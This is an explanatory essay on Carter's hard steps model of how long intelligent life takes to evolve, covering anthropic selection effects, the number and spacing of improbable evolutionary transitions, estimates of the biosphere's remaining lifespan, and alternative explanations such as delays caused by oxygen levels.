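# Carter's hard steps model and what the timing of intelligence implies

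## Carter's argument from our late arrival

The hard steps model is a simple mathematical account of how long evolution takes to produce intelligent life. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). He argued that civilizations like ours are probably very rare, based on little more than when humans appeared. Astrobiologists have since used the model to reason about life on other planets, and some have criticized it.

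The habitable window, T, is the whole period, past and future, during which a planet can support the life in question. A hard step is a development that intelligence requires and whose expected waiting time is longer than T. An easy step is also necessary, but its expected waiting time is so short compared with T that it almost surely happens. Carter later illustrated the difference with a die in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Throwing two sixes in a row is easy for a player with hundreds of throws and hard for a player with a dozen. The average wait is 42 throws, and the second player succeeds about one time in four.

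Evolution took about 4 billion years (4 Gyr) to get from the young Earth to a scientific civilization, and the Sun has enough hydrogen to shine steadily for about 10 Gyr. Carter began by noting that these times agree to within a factor of two or three. He could see no reason why they should, because the complexity of living things makes evolution slow, whereas the weakness of gravity makes stars burn slowly. As far as anyone could tell in advance, evolution might have needed a million years or a billion billion years to produce a civilization.

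### Observation selection effects

Physicists had faced a similar puzzle before. In 1937 Paul Dirac noticed that the age of the universe, in fundamental units, is close to a simple power of the strength of gravity, and he proposed that gravity weakens over time so that the match always holds. Robert Dicke pointed out in 1961 that observers like us need some stars to have burned out already, since those stars made the elements in our bodies, and others to be still burning. The universe must therefore be about as old as an ordinary star gets when such observers exist, and because that age depends on the strength of gravity, the match needs no new physics.

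Dicke had found an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can observe only from places and times where observers evolved. Carter illustrates this with a barn that is losing wheat. The owner suspects either mice or rats, thinks the two equally likely, and sets a mousetrap too small to hold a rat. The first animal it catches is a mouse. Unless mice are very scarce in the barn, the trap would have caught a mouse whether mice or rats were eating the wheat, so the odds stay even.

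Carter applied the same reasoning to life on Earth. Whether life starts easily on habitable planets or almost never does, the first planet we examine will have life on it, because we live there. Life on Earth is therefore not evidence for either view. We would learn a great deal from finding life on a second planet, if we had chosen that planet without regard to whether anything lived there.

Whitmire (2025) disputes this in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarizes the objection, which draws on a problem in the philosophy of science about evidence that everyone already had. Whitmire holds that one should ask how probable such evidence was before it occurred. Before life began, Earth was no different from any other lifeless planet of its kind, so it can be treated as a fair sample of them, and the fact that life arose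 here favours the view that life starts easily. If this is right, the same reasoning would also count heavily against any theory on which intelligence almost never evolves.

The weak point seems to be treating Earth as a sample. We study Earth because we evolved on it, not because someone picked it out when it was young and waited to see what happened. As long as the universe is large enough to contain some inhabited planet, its inhabitants will find themselves on one, however rare such planets are. If so, the mousetrap is the better analogy.

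### The three-way argument

The expected time is the average time evolution would take to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if conditions stayed favourable forever. Nobody can calculate it, so Carter asked how it might compare with T.

1. The processes that pace evolution have nothing directly to do with those that pace the Sun, so nothing ties the expected time to T.
2. It would therefore be a coincidence if the two were about equal. Either the expected time is much shorter than T or it is much longer.
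3. If it were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early in the window. It did not.
4. If it is much longer, most planets never produce observers at all. The few that do must produce them before the window closes, and there is no particular reason for them to do so in a tiny fraction of it. Observers should find that their own evolution took a time comparable with T.
5. So the expected time is probably much longer than T, and intelligence is rare.

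Critics have questioned the argument's starting assumption of independence and its assumption that nothing delayed evolution in the case where the expected time is short. If both assumptions hold, the case against a short expected time is very strong. If the arrival of intelligence is modeled as a single random event with a constant chance per year, and its expected time is a tenth of T, the chance that it still hasn't happened halfway through the window is about 0.7 percent. If the expected time is a hundredth of T, the chance is about 2 in 10²².

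Our late arrival gives very little support to the coincidence premise. Among planets where the event happens within the window, it falls in the second half about 50 percent of the time if the expected time is very long, and about 38 percent of the time if the expected time equals T. Late arrival is therefore only weak evidence for the first case over the second. The reason for ruling out an expected time about equal to T is the prior judgement that it was unlikely.

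How unlikely it is that the expected time is about equal to T depends on how wide a range one allows. If "about equal" means within a factor of about three either way, it covers one order of magnitude. Someone who gives equal weight to each of 20 orders of magnitude would start with a 5 percent probability that the two are about equal. If the range is centred on T, our late arrival raises this only to about 7 percent, and Carter's conclusion holds. But the argument is weak for someone confident that the expected time lies within three orders of magnitude centred on T, who would start at a third and end at about 40 percent.

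A wide range seems fair given how little we know. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) cite published estimates and models of how often life and complex life arise, which span 100 orders of magnitude. But a good theory of how the main transitions happened could narrow the range a lot. Carter called the argument probabilistic and less than watertight, though he thought the evidence rather strong.

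### The power law

To get more out of the timing than a bare "rare", Carter built a model. Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps, and that each has a constant chance λ per unit time of happening, so that its expected waiting time is β = 1/λ. The chance that a given step has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. Carter treated the steps as unordered, each free to happen independently of the others, and gave them all the same average rate. The chance that all n have happened by time t is then about

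(λt)ⁿ,

which grows as the nth power of the time available. Double the time, and a chain of three hard steps becomes eight times as likely to finish.

This chance is tiny on any one planet. But observers exist only where the chain did finish within T, so the relevant quantity is the chance of having finished by t given success by T. Dividing (λt)ⁿ by (λT)ⁿ gives

(t/T)ⁿ.

The average finishing time under this distribution is nT/(n+1), so the expected time left in the window is T/(n+1). Observers should on average find half the window left if there is one hard step, and a fifth if there are four. A single step is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, and several are needed to push the arrival towards the end.

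Real steps mostly have to come in order, since wings are no use to an animal with no eyes or other long-range sense. If n independent steps all fall within a time t, every order is about equally likely and only one of the n! possible orders is right, so the chance of success drops to (λt)ⁿ/n!. The factor n! is the same at t as at T, so it cancels, and so do the rates, even when they differ from step to step. Carter noted both points. The rule also works tolerably well when the steps are not extremely hard. For a single step whose expected waiting time equals T, the expected time left is 0.58T, compared with 0.5T from the formula.

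Because λ cancels, we cannot tell from the date of our arrival whether a step's expected waiting time is ten windows or ten billion. Carter remarked that a single step of the latter kind would be enough to make us alone in the galaxy, so a small n is not evidence that intelligence is common.

Waltham (2017), in *Star Masses and Star-Planet Distances for Earth-like Habitability*, observes that the hard steps model has the same mathematical form as the multistage model of cancer, in which a cell turns cancerous only after several unlikely mutations. The paper also notes that the cancer model agrees with the statistics of when cancers occur. Those statistics draw on many cases, but we know of only one case of intelligence.

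### One or two steps, and Carter's surprise

In 1983 Carter took the window to be the Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime, with roughly 5 Gyr behind us and 5 Gyr ahead. The chance of completing every hard step by the halfway point is then 1/2 for one step, 1/4 for two and 1/8 for three. He concluded that n, the number of hard steps, was one or two, and that larger values quickly became hard to reconcile with so much time remaining. That cutoff is a judgement, since a chance of 1/8 is unremarkable and even four steps, at 1/16, would not be rejected at the customary 5 percent level.

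The result surprised Carter. He had assumed that n was very large, because the fossil record seems to show fairly steady progress, with an important novelty, such as the placenta, appearing every hundred million years or so. If those novelties were hard steps, n would be several tens. He could think of two ways to resolve the discrepancy.

One possibility was that the habitable window is shorter than the life of the Sun. Ice ages show that the climate responds to influences nobody fully understands, and some unforeseen overheating or cooling might make Earth uninhabitable not long from now. Carter called this explanation ad hoc. He preferred to accept that n is small and that most of the celebrated advances were either easier than they look or unnecessary. He suggested that a civilization might have arisen among egg-laying animals, and that if we had hatched with wings, we would regard wings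 as a mark of any advanced creature.

### How long the biosphere has left

Climate science has since moved towards the explanation that Carter called ad hoc. The Sun brightens as it ages, which warms the Earth and speeds up weathering, the process in which rainwater and silicate rock take carbon dioxide out of the air and lock it in carbonates. This holds the temperature down but deprives plants of carbon dioxide, and nearly all complex life depends on plants. James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield had already estimated in 1982 that photosynthesis would fail within 100 million years, which would imply about forty hard steps. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting revised this to 900 million years in 1992, after allowing for plants such as maize that survive on very little carbon dioxide. Most estimates over the following three decades fell between 500 million and 1.3 billion years.

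Setting the time left equal to T/(n+1) gives n as the time elapsed divided by the time left. If the window opened 4.2 Gyr ago, when oceans were certainly present, and about 1 Gyr is left, n is about four. *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (Watson, 2008) gives the same best guess, with n below ten. Carter later raised his estimate to between four and eight, then settled on five or six after comparing the model with the dates of past transitions. Every later estimate surveyed in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) exceeds Carter's original estimate of two.

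These numbers are all uncertain because they rest on a single observation. Given a window of 5.2 Gyr, the chance that intelligence arrives with at least 1 Gyr left is 0.43 with four hard steps and 0.08 with twelve. Our arrival date is only about twice as probable with four steps as with one, and a little less than twice as probable with four as with twelve. Waltham ran a standard two-sided significance test, taking intelligence to have arrived 4 Gyr into a window of 5 Gyr, and could not exclude any n from 1 to 16 at the 5 percent level. Adding the date of the origin of life lowered the upper limit only to 12.

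The estimate of the time left has started to grow again. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argued that earlier models made weathering too sensitive to temperature and plants too delicate. Recent data suggest that carbon dioxide will fall more slowly than those models assumed, and some plants survive on less of it than the usual limit of 10 parts per million. Some plants also tolerate great heat. One grass, helped by a fungus that carries a virus, stays healthy through weeks of daily exposure to soil at 65 °C. In their model, heat kills the plants 1.6 to 1.86 Gyr from now, before they starve for lack of carbon dioxide. They calculated that with 4.4 Gyr elapsed and 1.86 Gyr left, n in Carter's model falls to about 2.4.

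Two later studies have tested that figure. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, also accounted for the weathering of rock on the ocean floor and random swings in volcanic carbon dioxide. Strong seafloor weathering shortened the remaining lifespan by about 0.3 Gyr. Under most plausible settings, a lifespan of more than 1 Gyr was still very likely and 1.86 Gyr was still possible, although volcanic swings much larger than those of the past billion years could make it shorter.

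Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model instead of the simple ones behind nearly all of this work, and found that the simple models had exaggerated the warming from a brighter Sun. They calculated two extreme cases. If weathering holds the temperature constant, carbon dioxide falls to 10 parts per million in 1.35 Gyr and to 1 part per million, which cactus-like plants and some water plants might tolerate, in 1.84 Gyr. If carbon dioxide stays constant, the planet becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 Gyr and for all of them in 1.87 Gyr.

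The table shows how n depends on these figures, assuming in every row that 4.2 Gyr have elapsed. The last column gives the result of Waltham's significance test applied only to the date of our arrival.

| Time left | Basis | Best-fitting n | Largest n not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Gyr | The Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime, as in Carter | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1 Gyr | Typical of models from 1992 to 2023 | 4.2 | 17 |
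| 1.35 Gyr | Haqq-Misra and Wolf, plants starve at 10 parts per million | 3.1 | 13 |
| 1.86 Gyr | Graham and colleagues, longest estimate | 2.3 | 10 |

Uncertainty about the start of the window matters less than uncertainty about its end. If heavy bombardment kept Earth uninhabitable until 3.9 Gyr ago rather than 4.4, the best-fitting n drops by only half a step, assuming 1 Gyr is left. The end could still move in either direction. Plants may adapt and extend the window, since the photosynthesis that maize uses has evolved at least 62 separate times, all probably within the last 35 million years. But in one three-dimensional model, Earth enters a runaway greenhouse, which would boil away the oceans, in only 1.1 Gyr, while in another this happens in about 2.2 Gyr.

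Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, assumes a total window of 5 to 6 Gyr and gets three to six steps from the basic model. The date of our arrival probably can't support a more precise estimate. Carter said in 2007 that two steps would be more likely than five or six if 2 Gyr or more remained. The longest new estimates of the remaining time are close to 2 Gyr, which would bring the number of steps most of the way back to the small number that surprised him in 1983.

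## What the dates of past transitions reveal

The date of our arrival is only one data point. We also know roughly when life began, when eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi) appeared, and when some eukaryotes began to reproduce sexually. If these transitions were hard steps, the model makes predictions about their dates.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the main prediction in an unpublished 1998 paper, *Must Early Life Be Easy?*. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the hard steps take about equally long on average, however much they differ in difficulty. The time left after the last step has the same average.

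### Five locks in one hour

*The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998), an essay on why we see no other civilizations, gives the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials of ten digits each, so each lock takes, on average, ten times as long as the one before. Only about one attempt in ten thousand opens all five within the hour. The last column gives the average times in those successful attempts.

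| | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lock 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Lock 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Lock 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Lock 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Lock 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left | | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about their usual time. Locks 4 and 5 take equally long, although one is ten times harder than the other. Lock 3, which is on the border between easy and hard, takes a little less time than they do.

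Suppose that n hard steps take times t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ. The probability density of that history is the product of the terms λᵢe^(−λᵢtᵢ). If every step is hard, each λᵢtᵢ is small, so the exponentials are all close to 1 and the product is close to λ₁λ₂...λₙ, which doesn't depend on the times. Every way of dividing the window among the n steps and the remainder is therefore about equally likely, however hard each step is.

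This is the same as dropping n points at random on a line of length T and taking them in order from left to right. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which all have the same distribution and an average length of T/(n+1). Easy steps use up some of the line, and if they take a total time E, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the average piece as (T − E)/(n+1). The result doesn't depend on the exact form of the model. Hanson reports in *New Hard Steps Results* that the statistician David Aldous extended it to chances that rise steadily with time and to branching trees of possible paths, though Aldous also warned against relying too much on simple models.

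Life's early origin is compatible with life being extremely rare, although many people have taken it as a sign that life starts easily. If life was the first of four hard steps in a window of 5.2 Gyr, the chance that it started within the first 0.4 Gyr is about 27 percent, whether its expected waiting time was a hundred billion years or vastly more.

### Testing the spacing

Hard steps should come at roughly similar intervals, so we can look for them in the fossil record. In 1998, Hanson identified five periods between major changes in the record, lasting from about 0.5 to 2 Gyr. He then adjusted this reading. Large complex cells appear in the record just as oxygen rises, so they may have evolved earlier but been too scarce to leave fossils. Brains have grown fairly steadily in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out, so if large brains required a hard step, it probably came before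 the two lineages split, about 0.3 Gyr ago. With these adjustments, Hanson estimated seven to nine hard steps with a typical interval of 0.3 Gyr, and predicted that about 0.3 Gyr remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

The prediction looks wrong. If the time left averages 0.3 Gyr and is roughly exponentially distributed, it has a 4 percent chance of exceeding 1 Gyr and a 0.2 percent chance of exceeding 1.86 Gyr, the top of the recent estimates. The evidence against the number of steps is weaker. Eight steps in a window of 5.2 Gyr should come about 0.6 Gyr apart, not 0.3, and would leave at least 1 Gyr about 18 percent of the time.

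Others have fitted the record with fewer steps. Carter matched six to the origin of life, photosynthesizing bacteria, eukaryotes, sex, large animals and humans, with gaps of about 0.6 to 1.3 Gyr between the dated ones. Watson calculated how the date of each step should vary and found that evenly spaced steps fitted several of the major transitions. An article in Nautilus lists Watson's seven candidates, which include the joining of early replicating molecules into chromosomes and the origin of the genetic code. Both must have happened by the time cells like today's existed. If that was within the first 0.4 Gyr of the window, or one thirteenth of it, then two or more of the seven steps came that early. The chance of this is about 10 percent if all seven were hard. It seems more likely that at least one of the two was easy, but 10 percent is too high to rule out that both were hard.

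Tests based on the spacing of hard steps are weak because the model places the steps at random times, which are not evenly spaced. The steps divide the window into pieces whose lengths are roughly exponentially distributed, so short pieces are common and a few are very long. Four hard steps make five pieces, and nearly half of all such pieces are either less than half or more than double the average length. The longest of the five averages about eleven times the length of the shortest. Estimates of the number of steps therefore vary widely. Taking a window of 5.4 Gyr, Hanson and colleagues get 3.9 hard steps from the 1.1 Gyr they assume is left, and 12.5 from the 0.4 Gyr that life took to appear.

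Earth's history is, if anything, a little more regular than the model predicts. With life at 3.8 Gyr ago, eukaryotes at 1.8, sex at 1.2, intelligence now and 1 Gyr remaining, no interval is shorter than 0.4 Gyr. Random points would be spaced at least this far apart about one time in seven. More importantly, a good fit proves little, because four innovations picked at random from the history of life would have dates with the same distribution, even if none of them were hard or necessary. People also usually choose their candidates after seeing the dates.

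Hanson replies in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that without hard steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the typical gap between transitions to match the time left in the habitable window. This argument has some force, but much of the coincidence is the one Carter started from, that we took a time comparable to the length of the window to appear. The dates of the earlier transitions seem to add only a little evidence.

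### Estimating the rates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fixed the list of transitions and used their dates to estimate how long each one should be expected to take. This left open the possibility that all of them were easy. Earlier work using the same dates mostly assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were.

Their model is Carter's with the transitions in a fixed order. Each transition has its own expected waiting time βᵢ, measured from the previous transition. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed waits t₁, ..., tₙ given the expected ones, and it equals the product of (1/βᵢ)e^(−tᵢ/βᵢ) over all n transitions. On its own, this likelihood heavily penalizes long expected waits. To correct for the observation selection effect, they divide it by the probability that all n transitions happen within T.

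When every βᵢ is very long, the product is close to 1/(β₁β₂...βₙ). The probability of finishing in time is close to Tⁿ/(n!β₁β₂...βₙ), from the power law for ordered steps. Dividing one by the other leaves

n!/Tⁿ,

which is the density for n random points in order. However long the expected waits become, the adjusted likelihood never falls below this constant by more than a trivial amount.

The main example uses the four dates above and a window that opened 4.2 Gyr ago and will close 1 Gyr from now, which makes the constant 0.033. If the expected waits equal the observed ones, the adjusted likelihood is 0.044, only a third higher than the constant. If they are a tenth of the observed ones, it is about 400 billion times lower than the constant. The dates therefore firmly rule out fast rates, but they can hardly distinguish waits of a few billion years from waits of a trillion trillion years.

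The rest depends on the prior, the probabilities assigned before looking at the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, and let each expected wait range from 10⁻¹⁴ Gyr, about the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10¹⁰ Gyr. They then calculated how much of the prior falls on rates that would give an Earth-like planet a reasonable chance of producing intelligence within its window.

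| Transitions included | Chance above 1 percent: before the dates | After the dates | Chance above 1 in 10¹²: before the dates | After the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 0.42 | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 0.27 | 0.0022 | 0.51 | 0.059 |
| Life, eukaryotes, sex, intelligence | 0.18 | 0.0003 | 0.39 | 0.014 |

With all four transitions, the weight on a chance above 1 percent falls from 0.18 to 0.0003, and the weight on a chance below 1 in 10²⁴ rises from 0.29 to 0.89. The observable universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so if the chance is that low, we should expect to be alone in it.

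These figures are less precise than they look. The dates rule out fast rates, but the remaining prior includes expected waits up to some nine orders of magnitude longer than the window. Intelligence is likely only if all four expected waits are near the short end of that range, and few combinations meet that condition. Because the dates exclude everything near the prior's lower limit for the waits, the figures depend little on that limit and heavily on the upper one.

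They therefore worked out how low the upper limit on expected waits would have to be to change the result. With three transitions, the limit must be no higher than about 40 Gyr to put even 10 percent of the weight on a success chance above 10 percent. Putting half the weight there requires a limit of about 6 Gyr, which is barely longer than the window and comes close to assuming that there are no hard steps. They consider such limits unrealistic because a transition might need a particular combination of N features, each either present or absent. Its rate would then fall as 2⁻ᴺ, and the expected wait could be immense. That judgment seems right for someone who has no idea how the transitions happened, but a biologist with a well-supported account of how eukaryotes arose might reasonably disagree.

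Uncertainty about the dates also weakens the result. In a version with only life and eukaryotes, where life took 0 to 0.9 Gyr and eukaryotes took 0.8 to 2.8 Gyr, 16 percent of the weight falls on a success chance above 1 percent. Finding a second, independent origin of a transition would have a much larger effect, because the probability of a repeat approaches zero as the expected wait grows. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so it can't have been very hard.

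The calculation also assumes that intelligence elsewhere needs similar transitions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that if there were a much easier route, most observers would have evolved that way, and we should expect to find that we did too.

### Whether our existence is evidence

So far the calculation has treated our existence as no evidence about how often intelligence evolves. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. With no other evidence, someone who accepts SIA should think a universe with 10 billion civilizations like ours is a billion times more likely than one with 10.

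SIA reverses the result. It multiplies the weight of each set of rates by the chance that those rates produce intelligence. The correction for selection divided the likelihood by that same chance, so the two cancel. This restores the original likelihood, which makes very long expected waits improbable. Under SIA, we should therefore expect planets like Earth to produce intelligence fairly reliably.

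Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that SIA leads to conclusions few people would accept. It makes an enormous or infinite universe almost certain before we consider any astronomical evidence. It favours any theory that posits enough observers, however bizarre, such as one on which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes". It would also undermine any scientific result that implied fewer observers. These are reasons to be suspicious of SIA, but they don't identify a mistake in the rule.

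Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, instead take the evidence to be that a particular person, Alice, exists and is the one doing the reasoning. The chance that someone exactly like Alice exists rises in proportion to the number of observers, as in SIA, but the chance of picking her at random from all the observers falls in the same proportion. The number of observers therefore cancels, leaving the probability that anyone exists at all.

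On this view, our existence is evidence only against rates so low that the whole universe would probably be empty. If the universe has N suitable planets, those rates give each planet a chance below roughly 1/N. Most of the probability in the four-transition example is on chances below 1 in 10²⁴, so that result requires a universe much larger than the part we can see, which many cosmologists think we have. The random pick is also disputed, because it is unclear which observers to include. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice makes no real difference if the group is large enough, but they leave a formal account to later work.

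### Newer evidence of early life

The estimated date of the first transition has recently become earlier. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero et al., 2024) estimates that LUCA, the last common ancestor of all living cells, lived about 4.2 Gyr ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33. The estimate uses genes that had already duplicated before LUCA lived. LUCA's descendants inherited both copies, so the same branchings appear twice in each gene family's tree, and each fossil date can be used twice to calibrate the rate of change. Some earlier studies excluded dates this old on the assumption that a heavy bombardment would have wiped out any life before about 3.8 Gyr ago, but the evidence for that bombardment has weakened.

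Earth had oceans by about 4.4 Gyr ago, roughly 0.2 Gyr before LUCA. Life had less time than that to start, because LUCA was already complex. Moody and colleagues infer that it had around 2,600 proteins and an early immune system, and lived among other microbes.

Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, argues that the early date of the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) favours life starting easily. The model has two steps, life and then intelligence, and treats intelligence as hard, which gives the lowest odds in favour of easy life. If life is easy, it will almost certainly have started by an early time t. If it is hard, the two steps fall like random points in the planet's habitable period, of length T, and the chance that the first comes before t is about 2t/T. The odds in favour of easy life are therefore T/(2t), a formula Kipping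 had already applied in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). Fossils from 3.7 Gyr ago give odds of 3.8 to 1, and disputed carbon traces from 4.1 Gyr ago give 8.7 to 1. LUCA gives 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians often call strong evidence.

This is consistent with Hanson's result and rests on the same mathematics. Hanson showed that we can't infer how hard a hard step was from its date. Kipping compares a hard step with an easy one, and an early date is more probable if the step was easy. But the odds in favour of an easy step depend on the number of hard steps, since with more random points the first one tends to fall earlier. With n hard steps including life, the chance that the first falls before t is about nt/T, so the odds become T/(nt). They drop to about 6.5 to 1 for four steps and about 4 to 1 for six. Someone who initially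 thought life was 20 times more likely to be a hard step than an easy one would still favour a hard step by about 3 to 1 after applying the four-step odds.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, found that the choice of prior mattered more than the early date of life's origin. Brewer and colleagues compared several published likelihoods and showed that they differ mainly in which facts they treat as already known. All of them flatten out at low rates of life's origin, until life becomes so rare that nobody would be likely to exist. When Brewer and colleagues use only the date of life's origin, which they take as 0.5 Gyr after Earth formed, the best-fitting rate has about three times the likelihood of an arbitrarily slow one.

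The 13 to 1 figure also depends on a single new date, the one for LUCA, and would be about 8 to 1 or 36 to 1 at the ends of that date's range. Carter suggested in 2007 that life might have begun on Mars and spent a substantial part of a billion years there before meteorites carried it to Earth, which would have left time for a hard first step. But Kipping estimates that Mars had no oceans before 4.5 Gyr ago, so with LUCA at 4.2 Gyr ago, a Martian origin adds only about 0.1 Gyr and lowers the odds only to 9 to 1.

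Intelligence can be very rare even if life starts easily. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran a version of their analysis that leaves out the origin of life and includes only eukaryotes and intelligence. It gave a probability of 0.012 that the chance of success exceeds 1 percent. This is lower than the 0.026 they found for life and intelligence, because eukaryotes took much longer to appear than life did.

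## Explanations of the late arrival without improbable steps

Carter's case against a short expected time assumes that nothing delayed evolution, and he found it hard to think of anything that could have. Geologists can more easily name possible delays. For example, animals need oxygen, and Earth's air held almost none for the first half of the planet's history. If intelligence had to wait for oxygen to rise, or for similar changes, it could be late without being improbable.

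### Four kinds of step

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson separates hard steps from three other things that life may need on the way to intelligence.

- The kind of photosynthesis that releases oxygen may have been a hard step, since it seems to have evolved only once.
- A delay step is a process that takes a roughly fixed time and then is complete. When bacteria began to release oxygen, the young Earth's surface and gases reacted with it and kept it from building up. Watson estimates that this lasted about 0.5 Gyr.
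- An enabling condition is a change in the environment that must occur before a step becomes possible. Humans could not have lived on Earth until oxygen reached more than half its present level.
- A try-once step has a single chance of success. A planet forms with a certain mass, composition and distance from its star, and if these are wrong, more time does not help.

A planet passes a try-once step immediately or never, so we can't use timing to tell how improbable the step was.

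A long series of easy steps behaves much like a delay step, because the random waits average out. A hundred steps averaging 40 million years each would take 4 Gyr in total, give or take about 0.4 Gyr. This would fit Carter's first impression of steady progress in the fossil record, but it would not explain why the total is close to the length of the habitable window.

### A link between evolution and starlight

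Livio (1999), in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, questioned Carter's premise that how fast life evolves is unrelated to how long its star lasts. Ultraviolet light kills cells at the wavelengths that DNA and proteins absorb, and ozone is the only gas likely to be in a planet's atmosphere that blocks those wavelengths well. Life on land may therefore have to wait for an ozone layer, which forms from oxygen. In Livio's example, the first oxygen comes from ultraviolet light splitting water vapour, so oxygen builds up faster around stars that emit more ultraviolet, which also burn out sooner.

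If τ is the star's lifetime, τ☉ the Sun's, and t the time until life can spread on land, Livio gets roughly

t/τ = 0.4 (τ/τ☉)^1.7.

The ratio of the time land life takes to appear to the star's lifetime is 0.4 for the Sun and about 0.12 for a star with half the Sun's lifetime. It reaches 1 at 1.7 times the Sun's lifetime, and stars that last longer than that die before land life can appear. Because long-lived stars outnumber short-lived ones, Livio concludes that most civilizations should find the two times roughly equal, even if nothing in their evolution was improbable.

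Livio meant this to show that a link is possible, not as a realistic model, and noted that Carter's argument applies again if planets deviate too much from the formula. The chemistry looks like the weak point, because Mills and colleagues treat photosynthesis as the only considerable source of oxygen in Earth's air, which would make the star's ultraviolet output much less important. In *Cosmology and Life* (2003), Livio still called Carter's argument "quite powerful and not easily refutable".

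### Waiting for oxygen

Intelligence can arrive late without any link between the delay and the star. Mills and colleagues make the most detailed case for this, using the five most popular candidates from eight earlier lists of hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 Gyr, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

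Mills and colleagues accept that this even spacing makes the hard steps model more plausible. But the spacing is more even than the model predicts. Four gaps between random points would be this similar only about 3 to 10 percent of the time. This may be because researchers tend to reject candidate steps that fall close together.

They propose instead that each transition happened once the environment allowed it. The table lists the conditions they consider, with oxygen as a share of today's level.

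| Transition | Possible requirement | When Earth met it | Early evidence of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Oceans, and no sterilizing impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 Gyr ago | 3.7 Gyr ago |
| Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis | Seas below about 70 °C | Disputed | 2.9 to 2.4 Gyr ago |
| Eukaryotes | 0.001 to 0.4 percent oxygen | By about 2.2 Gyr ago | About 1.65 Gyr ago |
| Animals | 0.1 to 1 percent oxygen | Disputed | About 0.6 Gyr ago |
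| Humans | 53 to 59 percent oxygen | About 0.4 Gyr ago | Present |

The estimate of the minimum oxygen humans need comes from the highest permanent settlements. Earth's air has reliably contained that much for only the last 9 percent of the planet's history, so on this view humans arrived fairly soon after the air could support them. Open fires need more oxygen, about 88 percent of today's level, but the air probably reached that level at around the same time.

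The case that low oxygen caused the delay is weaker for the other transitions. Eukaryotes appear at least 0.5 Gyr after there was enough oxygen for them, and perhaps more than 1 Gyr after, since the oldest fossils may belong to extinct relatives of the modern group. The air may also have held enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before they evolved. In one experiment, clumps of yeast grew larger with no oxygen and with 72 percent of today's level, but stayed small at 27 percent, so a small amount of oxygen may have delayed the first large organisms. But the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had flagella that stirred the water and brought in oxygen.

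An enabling condition can explain why a step did not happen earlier without explaining why it happened at all, as Mills and colleagues acknowledge. Living things produced the oxygen through photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was a hard step, the whole delay began with an improbable event. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis existed, oxygen would build up given enough time. If that buildup was unlikely, they say, the model would still hold, but with geological hard steps instead of biological ones.

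They describe their account as a testable alternative and do not claim to have falsified the hard steps model. Paul Davies, a cosmologist quoted by Nautilus, thinks the case is "far from proven either way".

### Transitions that seem to have happened once

Apart from timing, the main reason to think these transitions improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, evolved about 40 times. Mills and colleagues give three possible explanations for a transition that appears unique:

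1. It was improbable.
2. The first success blocked later ones.
3. It happened several times, but the other cases died out without trace.

The first success can block later ones through competition. Once the first oxygen-producing bacteria were widespread, a half-evolved rival would have had little chance against them. The first success can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. For example, life probably began without oxygen and later added oxygen to the air.

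In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij looked at innovations that had evolved repeatedly and fairly recently. Of the groups with a fossil record that had independently evolved one of these innovations, 50 to 75 percent contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out. Vermeij also found that supposedly unique innovations tend to be older than repeated ones, as we should expect if time erases the evidence of other cases.

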